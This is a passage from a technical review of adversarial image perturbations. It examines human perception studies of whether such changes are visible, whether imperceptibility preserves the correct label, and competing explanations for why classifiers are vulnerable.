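Laidlaw and colleagues gave their participants less time. On Mechanical Turk, people saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then a second image for a second. They then answered whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and covered seven attacks, each at three limits. The table shows how often people answered "different":

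| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ limit of 2, 4 or 8 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 limit of 600, 1,200 or 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Slight shifts of pixels within the image (StAdv) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS limit of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, step-by-step attack (PPGD) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
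| LPIPS limit of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, penalty-based attack (LPA) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The rate was only about 3 percentage points higher with an L∞ limit of 2, about 7 points higher with a limit of 4, and about 35 points higher with a limit of 8. Doubling the limit from 4 to 8 therefore raised the excess over identical pairs about fivefold.

Again, the attack with the larger norm was not the one people noticed more often. People noticed perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8 less often than those with an L2 limit of 2,400, although an L∞ perturbation that uses its full budget on a 224 × 224 pixel image has an L2 norm of about 3,100. L2 attacks can concentrate their changes in a few places, which may make them easier to see.

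LPIPS fitted the answers much better. Laidlaw and colleagues compared each attack's average LPIPS distance with its share of "different" answers. With AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, the correlation was 0.94. A normally trained ResNet-50 did slightly less well, and even a network with random weights did better than the L2 norm.

The correlation is between averages, so it shows that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack by how visible they are, but not that it can predict whether someone will notice the change in a particular photograph. When the two LPIPS-limited attacks were both held to a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by one and 27% of those made by the other. The step-by-step attack may have stayed further below the limit, which is only a maximum, but an LPIPS limit alone evidently does not determine how visible a change is.

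The penalty-based attack maximises the lead of the wrong class minus λ · max(0, d(x, x̂) − ε), where λ is a weight, d is the LPIPS distance and ε is the limit on that distance. The penalty has the same form as the hinge term in Xiao and colleagues' generator loss, which uses the L2 norm instead. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the attack as imperceptible, but at the limit of 0.5 that they used to test their classifiers, people noticed 27% of the changes.

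They also built a defence called perceptual adversarial training, which replaces the usual L∞ or L2 limit with an LPIPS limit. They tested it on ImageNet-100, a subset with a tenth of ImageNet's classes. A ResNet-50 trained this way stayed correct under all five other attacks in the table on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% after ordinary adversarial training with an L2 limit and 0.5% with an L∞ limit. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after normal training, and the penalty-based attack still cut its accuracy to 2.4%.

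### Spotting an altered image on its own

"Unrestricted" attacks drop the pixel limit and try to make changes that look natural, such as recolouring a background wall. Their inventors often describe the results as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks with 346 participants, who gave 34,600 ratings.

Each participant rated 50 unmodified ImageNet photographs and 50 images altered by one of the attacks. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Images appeared one at a time and were selected at random, so a participant might not see both versions of the same photograph. Before starting, participants had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. The study also included six attention checks.

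Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to judge whether an attack is imperceptible, because an ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference without proving that there is none. An attack passes if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images lie within 0.2 points of each other.

| Attack | How it alters the image | Real images | Altered images | Gap | Success on the classifier |
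|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | samples a similar image from a generative model | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | searches a diffusion model's internal representation | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 42.8% |
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| DiffAttack | adjusts a diffusion model's internal representation | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | recolours regions with a colourisation model | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
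| Natural Color Fool | recolours segments with colours from real scenes | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92.2% |

All six attacks failed this test by a wide margin. AdvPP was the hardest to spot, but its gap was still more than five times the tolerance, and it fooled the classifier on only 8.1% of images. For each of the other five, people rated the altered images at least "probably modified" on average.

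Real photographs mostly received average ratings between 0.6 and 1.0, which shows how much people doubt genuine pictures when they are looking for alterations. Participants who saw images from AdvPP or ACA also gave the real photographs their lowest ratings, so a person's suspicion of one image evidently depends partly on the other images in the set.

The experiment makes detection easier in two ways. First, participants knew that some images were altered and had practised finding them, so the results are weak evidence of what people would notice when scrolling past a picture without looking for alterations. Second, the attacked classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that fooling such a classifier may take more obvious changes than fooling an ordinary one. The participants' ratings also don't measure how visible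 a perturbation with a budget of 10 is, because these attacks have no limit on pixel changes.

Automated measures differed greatly from people's ratings. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures of image quality into one score, and Natural Color Fool scored best, although people had rated its images as the most clearly altered. They also compared the ratings of individual images with 15 measures that judge an altered image against its original. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, but its correlation with the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three attacks. This is far below the 0.94 for LPIPS, but the two figures measure different things, because Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages for whole attacks and their participants compared pairs of images.

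The vision-language model GPT-4o was not a reliable substitute for people either. Given the same rating scale, it classified 95.8% of the real photographs as real but only 29.5% of AdvPP's images as altered.

### Is a budget of 10 invisible?

The usual generator budget of 10 grey levels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged "quasi-imperceptible", meets the claim that the numerical change is small.

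Direct comparisons suggest that many people would see the change. With an L∞ limit of 8, Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed a difference in 39% of pairs after looking at each image for one second, and a limit of 10 would probably raise that share. Half of Sen and colleagues' participants had noticed the fast gradient sign method's pattern on the panda by about 4 levels, and a perturbation of 10 levels at full strength is 2.5 times as strong. Their test was more sensitive because participants could take their time, step back and forth between versions and concentrate on finding the change.

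People noticed 12% of the changes at an L2 limit of 1,200 and 51% at 2,400. The rate at the alternative budget of 2,000 is harder to estimate, because it could be anywhere between those two figures.

Both studies are limited evidence about generators. Laidlaw and colleagues made their L∞ perturbations against classifiers trained to resist them, which may look different from perturbations that fool an ordinary classifier. Sen and colleagues used only three photographs. Neither study tested patterns from a trained generator like those of Poursaeed and colleagues, NAG, or Nakka and Salzmann. These patterns are often regular, such as the small circles Nakka and Alahi found, and they tend to use most of the allowed change across the whole picture. In smooth areas like a clear sky, they could well be easier to see than irregular noise of the same strength.

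The closest evidence on people who see only the altered image comes from a small study by Shaar and colleagues. Participants recognised most images from a strong per-image attack as modified. That attack had a budget of 16 levels, so the result does not settle whether a pattern of 10 levels would make people suspicious. Attacks with the same budget may also use very different shares of it.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how much attacks on vision-language models change the image, all with an L∞ limit of 16. The figures appear to be averages per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts them to grey levels on that assumption. M-Attack is the method from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, and M-Attack-V2 is its successor.

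| Attack | Average absolute change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 |

AnyAttack and SSA-CWA change almost every value by nearly the full 16 levels, while M-Attack stays well below the limit on average. Two studies with the same budget can therefore show participants perturbations of quite different strength. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small human perception study and concluded that M-Attack-V2 images look comparable to M-Attack images, but this compares the two attacks with each other and does not show that either is invisible.

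AnyAttack may be the only trained generator in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues say it matches images to one another "with large-scale pretraining and fine-tuning". The pretraining suggests, but does not confirm, that a network learns to produce the perturbations. If it does, AnyAttack's use of nearly the full budget fits the tendency of trained perturbations to reach a hard limit.

Two studies have tested whether people notice DiffAttack's changes. Wang and colleagues class DiffAttack as generation-based, although it adjusts each image separately instead of training a generator. Participants in Shaar and colleagues' study took more than half of its images for originals, while those in SCOOTER rated its images, on average, between "probably" and "definitely" modified. SCOOTER used a more robust classifier, which may have forced larger changes, and its practice pairs may have made participants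 better at finding them. Even for a single attack, a detection rate holds only for a particular classifier, task and group of viewers.

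## What follows if people see no change?

Research on adversarial perturbations rests on an inference. If people cannot tell two images apart, both have the same correct label, so a classifier that labels them differently has made an error. Most studies replace the condition about people with one that is easier to check, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. The perturbation is within ε, so people cannot tell the altered image from the original.
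2. People cannot tell the images apart, so the correct label is the same.
3. The correct label is the same, so a changed prediction is an error.

The conclusion can hold even if people notice the change. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues deliberately made noticeable perturbations and assumed only that they were too small to change the true class. Someone who notices faint noise over a robin still calls it a robin. A perturbation would have to change what the picture shows to justify the classifier's response, and evidence that people can often detect the perturbation does not by itself establish that.

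### Small changes that alter what people see

A norm limits how much the pixel values change, but a change within that limit can still alter what the image depicts. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used such changes to build "invariance-based" adversarial examples. The correct label changes while the classifier's answer stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

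The experiment used MNIST digits. For each image, a program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match in pixel values, after trying small rotations, shifts and changes of slant and size. It then changed the original to look more like that match. The L0 version copied only the strokes that seemed to matter, which changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. The L∞ version changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither version used the classifiers under test.

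Each of 40 people labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered digits and the rest a random mix of both kinds of altered digit. The table shows the results per 100 images:

| Images | Most common answer was a new label | At least 70% agreed on a new label | At least 70% kept the original label | No such agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| L0 version | 55 | 48 | 34 | 18 |
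| L∞ version | 21 | 14 | 74 | 12 |

Jacobsen and colleagues then ran six classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. On the L∞ examples, five classifiers never agreed with people, and the sixth agreed in 5% of cases, or about one digit. Whenever a classifier was wrong, it had kept the original label.

Adversarial training encourages this kind of error by penalizing a classifier for changing its answer within ε of a training image. If people read a different digit somewhere within that distance, a classifier that keeps its answer is wrong there. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same label, so no perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless. A more realistic classifier might round every pixel value to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. Raising background values from 0 to 0.3 then does not change the prediction, but a row of such pixels can form a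 grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that robustness training makes classifiers more vulnerable to such changes. The undefended classifier also disagreed with people on every L∞ example, so the defended ones could not do worse. On the 55 L0 examples, the undefended classifier agreed with people 54% of the time, compared with 38% for one built to resist L0 changes, a difference of about nine examples. Another defended classifier reached 58%. In a 2020 follow-up with Florian Tramèr as first author, the same five researchers described the conflict between stability and sensitivity as a fundamental trade-off.

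The percentages for MNIST do not carry over to photographs perturbed within the usual generator limit of 10 grey levels. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is about 77 levels, nearly eight times as large. With a limit of 10, an attacker can reduce the contrast between an object and its background by at most 20 levels, so an object that stood out by 50 levels still stands out by at least 30. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants made relatively few errors when they classified single perturbed photographs, even with a limit of 16.

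An L2 limit leaves more room to change what the picture shows because the attacker can concentrate the perturbation in a small area. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. Erasing the ball changes the photograph by 23.2 in L2 distance, slightly less than the 24.3 of a nearly imperceptible perturbation of the whole picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these sizes suggest, 23.2 is about 5,900 on the 0–255 scale, almost three times the generator budget of 2,000. But that budget is enough to change a 23 × 23 pixel patch by 50 levels in all three colours, which could erase a small, faint object.

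### Large changes that leave the prediction alone

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made images that people could no longer recognise but a classifier still labelled correctly. His attack lowers the loss for the correct label while keeping the image at least a chosen L2 distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 kept the correct label with nearly 100% confidence up to an L2 distance of 16, which is a root-mean-square change of about 74 grey levels per value.

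Whether people really do worse than the classifier is the central question, and most of Borji's evidence on it comes from proxies. He used a second classifier, VGG-11, and another trained on outlines alone to estimate how recognisable the images were. A pilot with five people supplied 260 human judgements. For comparison, he added random noise of the same L2 size to the same originals. The table shows the percentage recognised correctly:

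| Who or what labelled the images | Human data? | Original | L2 distance 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, attack | yes | 85 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| People, random noise | yes | 85 | 50 | 44 | 5 |
| VGG-11, attack | no | 93 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| VGG-11, random noise | no | 93 | 20 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Outline classifier, attack | no | 60 | 19 | 13 | 10.5 |

The pilot supports the claim that a gap exists, although the 8% comes from only 12 judgements. It does not support Borji's further claim that the attack leaves more recognisable structure than random noise does. VGG-11 recognised far more of the attacked images than of the noisy ones, but the difference for people was small and uncertain. VGG-11 also failed on noisy images that people could often read, so its results may reflect its sensitivity to noise.

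There are no human data for ImageNet photographs. Borji used CLIP as a proxy for human viewers, and the comparison with noise gave the opposite result. CLIP recognised 33% of the images with the largest attack and 61% of those with equally large noise.

Adversarial training did not prevent the attack. One adversarially trained classifier kept 45% accuracy under an ordinary small-perturbation attack, but Borji's attack succeeded against it every time. The undefended classifier was just as vulnerable, so this result cannot show whether Jacobsen and colleagues are right that robustness training makes the problem worse. It does show that a classifier can resist small changes and still fail to respond to large ones.

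### Limits that depend on direction and class

Since equal norms can hide different changes of meaning, one remedy is to measure a perturbation by where it leads. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a direction unsafe if a long enough step along it changes the true label. They estimate these directions from training images of other classes. For an image x, a perturbation δ and an image x̃ from another class, let u be the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. Their measure, Projected Displacement, is

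d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all x̃, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β · ‖x̃ − x‖₂),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers in direction u. With β = ½, their usual choice, a value of 1 means that the perturbation has gone halfway to some image of another class. For ImageNet they keep 50 images per class, which gives 49,950 directions for each photograph.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the only image from another class differs from it by (100, 0). The changes (50, 0), (30, 40), (0, 50) and (−50, 0) all have an L2 norm of 50, but their Projected Displacements are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.

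Muthukumar and colleagues compared two ways of changing a photograph. One was to replace it with a photograph that has a different label. The other was to apply one of 150 versions of common image damage, such as blur, noise and compression, which they treat as harmless. No L∞ limit could exclude the replacements without also excluding much of the damage. Projected Displacement could separate most of the replacements from most of the damage, about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance based on human similarity judgements. The researchers ran no human study, so their assumption that people would still recognise the damaged photographs is based on inspection.

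The measure also depends on which images represent each class. Painting a small fire truck into the corner of a cat photograph changes what people see, but the change may not point towards any of the 50 stored fire truck images, because the trucks in them have other positions and sizes. Jacobsen and colleagues rotated, shifted and resized their training digits to deal with the same problem.

A second version takes the class hierarchy into account. It multiplies the denominator by W, a WordNet distance between the two classes that lies between 0 and 1. If W were 0.2 for tabby cat and tiger cat and 1 for tabby cat and fire truck, going a tenth of the way to a tiger cat would count five times as much as going a tenth of the way to a fire truck. The permitted set therefore allows only smaller changes toward similar classes. A classifier may confuse two kinds of cat after a moderate change and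 still count as robust, but it has to distinguish cats from fire trucks even after larger changes.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure by attacking six adversarially trained classifiers with an L∞ limit of 16/255, then adding the new limit. Accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32% for the most robust classifier and from 4% to 17% for another. They interpret the increase as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe perturbations. But an extra limit can never help an attacker, and they shrank existing perturbations to fit the new limit instead of searching for the most effective ones within it.

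Their notation also implies that Projected Displacement had to stay below 16/255, or about 0.063. Under that limit, an image can move no more than about 3% of the way to an image of another class, far less than it takes to turn one object into another. The higher accuracies therefore don't show that the original L∞ limit had allowed changes of meaning. Adding the class weights changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that the classifiers fail to separate even distant classes, but an attack designed for the weighted limit might have given a different result.

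### Chains of indistinguishable images

Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* defines closeness by what people can tell apart instead of by pixel differences. It calls two different inputs Doppelgängers if a person cannot tell them apart in a given situation, and adversarial Doppelgängers if a classifier also gives them different labels. This definition doesn't depend on a norm matching what people see.

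Indistinguishability is often not transitive, meaning that A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. Suppose people notice a difference in brightness only when it exceeds 2%. They cannot tell a patch of brightness 100 from one of 101.5, or 101.5 from 103, but they can tell 100 from 103. A classifier that sorts such patches into "dark" and "light" must switch labels at some brightness, so however it is trained, it will give different labels to some pairs of patches that nobody can tell apart.

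Kamberov generalises the example by grouping together all inputs connected by a chain of indistinguishable pairs. A classifier can avoid adversarial Doppelgängers only if it gives every input in a group the same label. If it uses more labels than there are groups, some indistinguishable pair must receive different labels.

Changing one of the 150,528 values in a digital photograph by one grey level is almost certainly invisible. A series of at most 150,528 × 255, or about 38 million, such changes can turn any photograph into any other. If every change is invisible, the rule that indistinguishable images always share a label gives every possible image the same label.

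An invisible change to a clear image, such as a sharp photograph of a tabby cat, does not change its correct label, so a classifier that switches from the correct label to another has made a mistake. This reasoning does not hold for every possible image. Some images partway between a tabby cat and a fire truck have no obvious correct label, and a changed prediction on one of them need not be a mistake. Most test photographs are probably clear, although some classes, such as closely related dog breeds, leave more room for doubt.

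Kamberov also argues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. If a classifier is accurate enough on every class, each image it gets wrong has a Doppelgänger that it gets right. For example, say a class makes up 10% of all images, and every image's set of Doppelgängers makes up at least 0.1%. If the classifier gets more than 99% of the class right, its mistakes in that class make up less than 0.1% of all images, so they can't include all of any image's Doppelgängers. Correcting mistakes then also removes adversarial Doppelgängers. But the proof assumes that a classifier without adversarial Doppelgängers is possible, which the chain argument rules out for the set of all digital images. The proof could still apply to a smaller set, such as natural photographs, if there are gaps between the classes.

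### When is a changed prediction an error?

Even if both images have the same correct label, a changed prediction shows only that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, and the original prediction may be the wrong one. Under Muthukumar and colleagues' definition, a perturbation of zero counts as adversarial if the classifier already mislabels the original image. The fooling rate does not depend on whether the original prediction was right.

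When two images look the same to people but a classifier labels them differently, both labels can be correct. Kamberov shows two pictures of a cat that most people cannot tell apart, which the classifier MobileNetV2 labels "tabby" and "Persian". A tabby coat is a pattern and Persian is a breed, so the same cat can be both. The change counts as an error only because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. If the label changed from "tabby" to "fire truck", the new label would be wrong even if a photograph could have several.

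The inference also assumes that people can judge the correct answer by looking. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer does not depend on what people think. A program that checks whether someone has edited an image file should give different answers for the original and the perturbed version, even if they look identical.

A perturbation can also lower the top score without changing the predicted label. A classifier whose confidence in "robin" drops from 98% to 60% is still right, and no one has measured a correct probability for that photograph. If people find the two pictures equally clear, there is good reason to want similar scores for consistency, but the correct label doesn't require them. The same applies to the order of the other 999 classes, which ImageNet doesn't specify.

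### Can a perturbation influence people?

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for classifiers also mislead people who have very little time to look at the image. They made a separate perturbation for each photograph, using ten convolutional networks at once. To imitate the human eye, they put a blurring layer in front of each network, with more blur towards the edges of the image. Each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels, which is enough to be noticeable.

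Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial, a photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted further visual processing. The participant then had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Besides the unaltered photographs, there were three kinds of perturbed image:

- Some carried a perturbation towards the other class in the pair, such as a cat perturbed towards "dog".
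- As a control, others carried the same kind of perturbation flipped upside down. This keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped version changed the predictions of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images.
- The remaining images showed something else entirely, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", so that both available answers were wrong. The budget here was 40.

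People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, with the same classes, budget and number of participants, and report that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. When neither answer was right, people chose the class the perturbation favoured more often than chance in all three pairs. This second result matters more, because a perturbation that only hid the cat's features could explain the extra mistakes but not a preference for "dog" in a picture of an aeroplane.

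Elsayed and colleagues were confident that the perturbations did not change the true class for someone with unlimited time. But when Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people as long as they wanted to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Most answers were still correct, but at a budget of 32 some of the effect may come from hidden detail.

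To test smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants.

| Experiment | The two versions | Question | Choices above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
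| 2 | a cat perturbed to raise the "cat" score, and the same cat perturbed to lower it | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | an object perturbed towards one class, and the same object perturbed towards another | Which is more like the first class? In other blocks of trials: the second? | 5 to 7 points |

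The first two experiments also used dogs, birds and bottles. Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In experiment 2, people might simply have chosen the sharper cat. In experiment 3, the aligned perturbation was easier to see than its mirror image, though further tests indicated that people did not choose on that basis. Experiment 4 rules out a fixed preference for one picture because the answers changed with the question. However, the question can seem absurd, as when people are asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

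The effect grew with the perturbation budget. At 2 grey levels it was already measurable but small (Cohen's d of 0.18 to 0.20). The result in experiment 4 was not due to a few unusual pictures, and people were not more sensitive to perturbations that were more visible by a structural similarity measure.

In another experiment, with a budget of 16, people compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a network based on self-attention, the mechanism in vision transformers. They chose the self-attention network's pictures as more like the intended class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. That network's perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely.

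A bias in a forced choice does not show that people misperceive the image. Someone who picks the more cat-like of two omelette pictures may still see both as omelettes. The bias was also small at a perturbation budget of 2 in experiment 4, where people chose in line with the perturbation 52% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and people guessed on the rest, it determined only 4% of them. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose in line with them 85.3% of the time, which corresponds to about 71% by the same calculation.

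Even so, the results show that a change too faint to notice can affect people. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak influence on each person could matter across a large population, and that an attacker might try to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. They tested only object classes, so it is unknown whether perturbations can affect judgements of trustworthiness.

The perturbations in these studies were designed to target specific classes and were made using several networks at once, none of them with a trained generator. Experiment 2 is closest to an attack that lowers the top score, because one of its two pictures had a lower score for the correct class. But the other picture had a higher score for that class, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from lowering the score.

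### Can people guess the classifier's answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a classifier had given an image. In one experiment, 200 people judged 48 patterns that had no obvious subject but that the classifier AlexNet labelled as familiar objects. Asked to choose between AlexNet's label and a random alternative, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. When people chose from all 48 labels, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

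Most of these images are not slightly altered photographs, so people's success with them does not show that small perturbations change how a picture looks. Zhou and Firestone tested this more directly with 100 altered handwritten digits, but they did not let participants choose the original digit. Participants picked the classifier's answer more often than chance on 73% of the digits, so they could evidently find some resemblance to it when their own first answer was unavailable. Some of the alterations were also large, covering up to 14% of the pixels.

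Zhou and Firestone mostly report how many people or images showed above-chance agreement, which is a poor measure of how strong the agreement was. With 48 labels, chance is about 2%, so a person could be reliably above chance and still disagree with the classifier on most images. According to Veerabadran and colleagues' summary, Dujmović and colleagues argued in 2020 that the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

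Both sides can be right about the facts, because people may detect traces of the classifier's answer when an experiment forces them to look for it, yet still give the original answer when they can respond freely. The label-preservation argument depends on the answer people give freely.

### What closeness supports

The table assumes a clear photograph, a label that people can judge by looking, and a change that they do not notice.

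| Claim about the two images | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same correct label | Yes | An invisible change does not turn a clear picture of one thing into a picture of another. |
| A classifier that labels them differently is wrong at least once | Yes, if only one label is correct | The wrong answer may be the one for the original. |
| The classifier gives them the same scores | No | The top score can fall a long way before the label changes. |
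| They have the same internal features | No | Feature-level attacks push a network's activations apart within a small pixel budget. |
| The classes stay in the same order | No | Attacks can move the old label hundreds of places down the ranking. |
| The change has no effect on people | No | A budget of 2 grey levels slightly biased forced choices. |
| A classifier that gives both the same label also handles other changes well | No | It may keep its answer when the correct label changes, or when people can no longer recognise the image. |

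## Why do classifiers react to changes people do not see?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial perturbations exist. The leading explanations concern how a classifier adds up its inputs, which features it relies on, and the shape of its class regions. These explanations are compatible. Adversarial training gives some evidence about each, because it changes the classifier instead of the attack.

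### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. A linear score multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights are its gradient, so the most an attacker can change it with an L∞ budget of ε is ε times the number of inputs times the mean absolute weight. With 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 10/255 and a mean absolute weight of 0.001, the score moves by

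150,528 × 10/255 × 0.001 ≈ 5.9.

Each value contributes only 0.00004 on average. But if the top logit falls by 5.9 and the others stay the same, the ratio of the top class's probability to any other class's probability shrinks by a factor of about 365.

The total is this large only because every change has the right sign. If all weights have a size of 0.001 and each value moves up or down by 10/255 at random, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by 0.015. That is less than the total by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528. Human vision presumably doesn't weight and sum the changes as this classifier does, so people see faint noise at most.

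The number of pixels alone does not explain the vulnerability. The photograph's score is also a sum over 150,528 inputs, so the top class may have a large lead as well. A fall of 5.9 changes the label if the lead is 3 but not if it is 20. The argument holds only if training produces weights for which the sum of their absolute values is large compared with the usual lead, and linearity doesn't explain why training would do that.

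Real classifiers are also not linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that linearity does not easily explain why iterated attacks work better than one-step attacks. If a score were exactly linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and ten small steps would produce the same image as one large step. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten steps fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as one, although the single step still worked on about half the images and transferred better to other networks. A roughly linear part of the score seems to account for much of the vulnerability, and different networks may share that part.

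### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training produces such sensitive classifiers because photographs contain patterns that help to predict the label but that people don't use. They call these patterns non-robust features. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns them along with the parts people look for, such as ears and wheels. A small perturbation can reverse the faint patterns without changing the ears or wheels.

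Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain features of this kind:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class at random and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier predict it.
3. They gave the perturbed image the target's label. A dog perturbed towards "cat" now had the label "cat", although people would still see a dog.
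4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Most labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. The new classifier still got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. A stricter version of the experiment gave every image of a class the same wrong label. If all dogs are labeled as cats, a classifier that learns from visible shapes will mistake dogs in the test images for cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which the classifier could have reached only by learning from the perturbations.

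This explanation also accounts for transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar faint patterns. The small circles that Nakka and Alahi found partly fit this explanation, but they are not a feature beyond human perception, because people can see such a texture when it is strong enough.

Predictive features explain many adversarial perturbations, but others depend on the quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one classifier but did not transfer to others. A new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. The slight bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found in forced choices also suggests that people make some use of predictive features.

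Salvatore and colleagues raise another objection, finding that the whole set of images assigned to a class is smaller in robust networks. They think this goes beyond ignoring particular features. The objection is less convincing, because a network that stops responding to faint patterns would probably also stop recognising objects in noise.

### Boundaries close to the images

Natural photographs make up a small part of the space of all possible images. Researchers often picture them as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Moving along this surface turns one plausible photograph into another. An image leaves the surface when it gains patterns that no camera would record.

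In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training first pulls the boundary between classes close to the surface on which the training images lie, then bends it into shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of another. Every training image ends up on the correct side of the boundary, but the boundary is only a short distance away in a direction off the surface.

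Suppose an image has just two coordinates, one along the surface and one off it. The top class leads by 5, and the gradient of this lead is (1, 10). An attacker who stays on the surface has to move 5 units to change the label. The shortest step that changes the label is only 5/√(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.50 units long, and it points almost straight off the surface. This would explain why computed perturbations tend to look like noise rather than parts of another object.

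Shamir and colleagues tested the model by estimating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Adversarial perturbations confined to the estimated surface had to be much larger than those pointing off it. However, Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that adversarial examples also exist on the surface, so dimples cannot be the whole explanation. The model also explains transfer only with the added assumption that separately trained networks form dimples in similar directions.

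### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the probability passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal axes, it equals

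(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

Three equal variances give a value of 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

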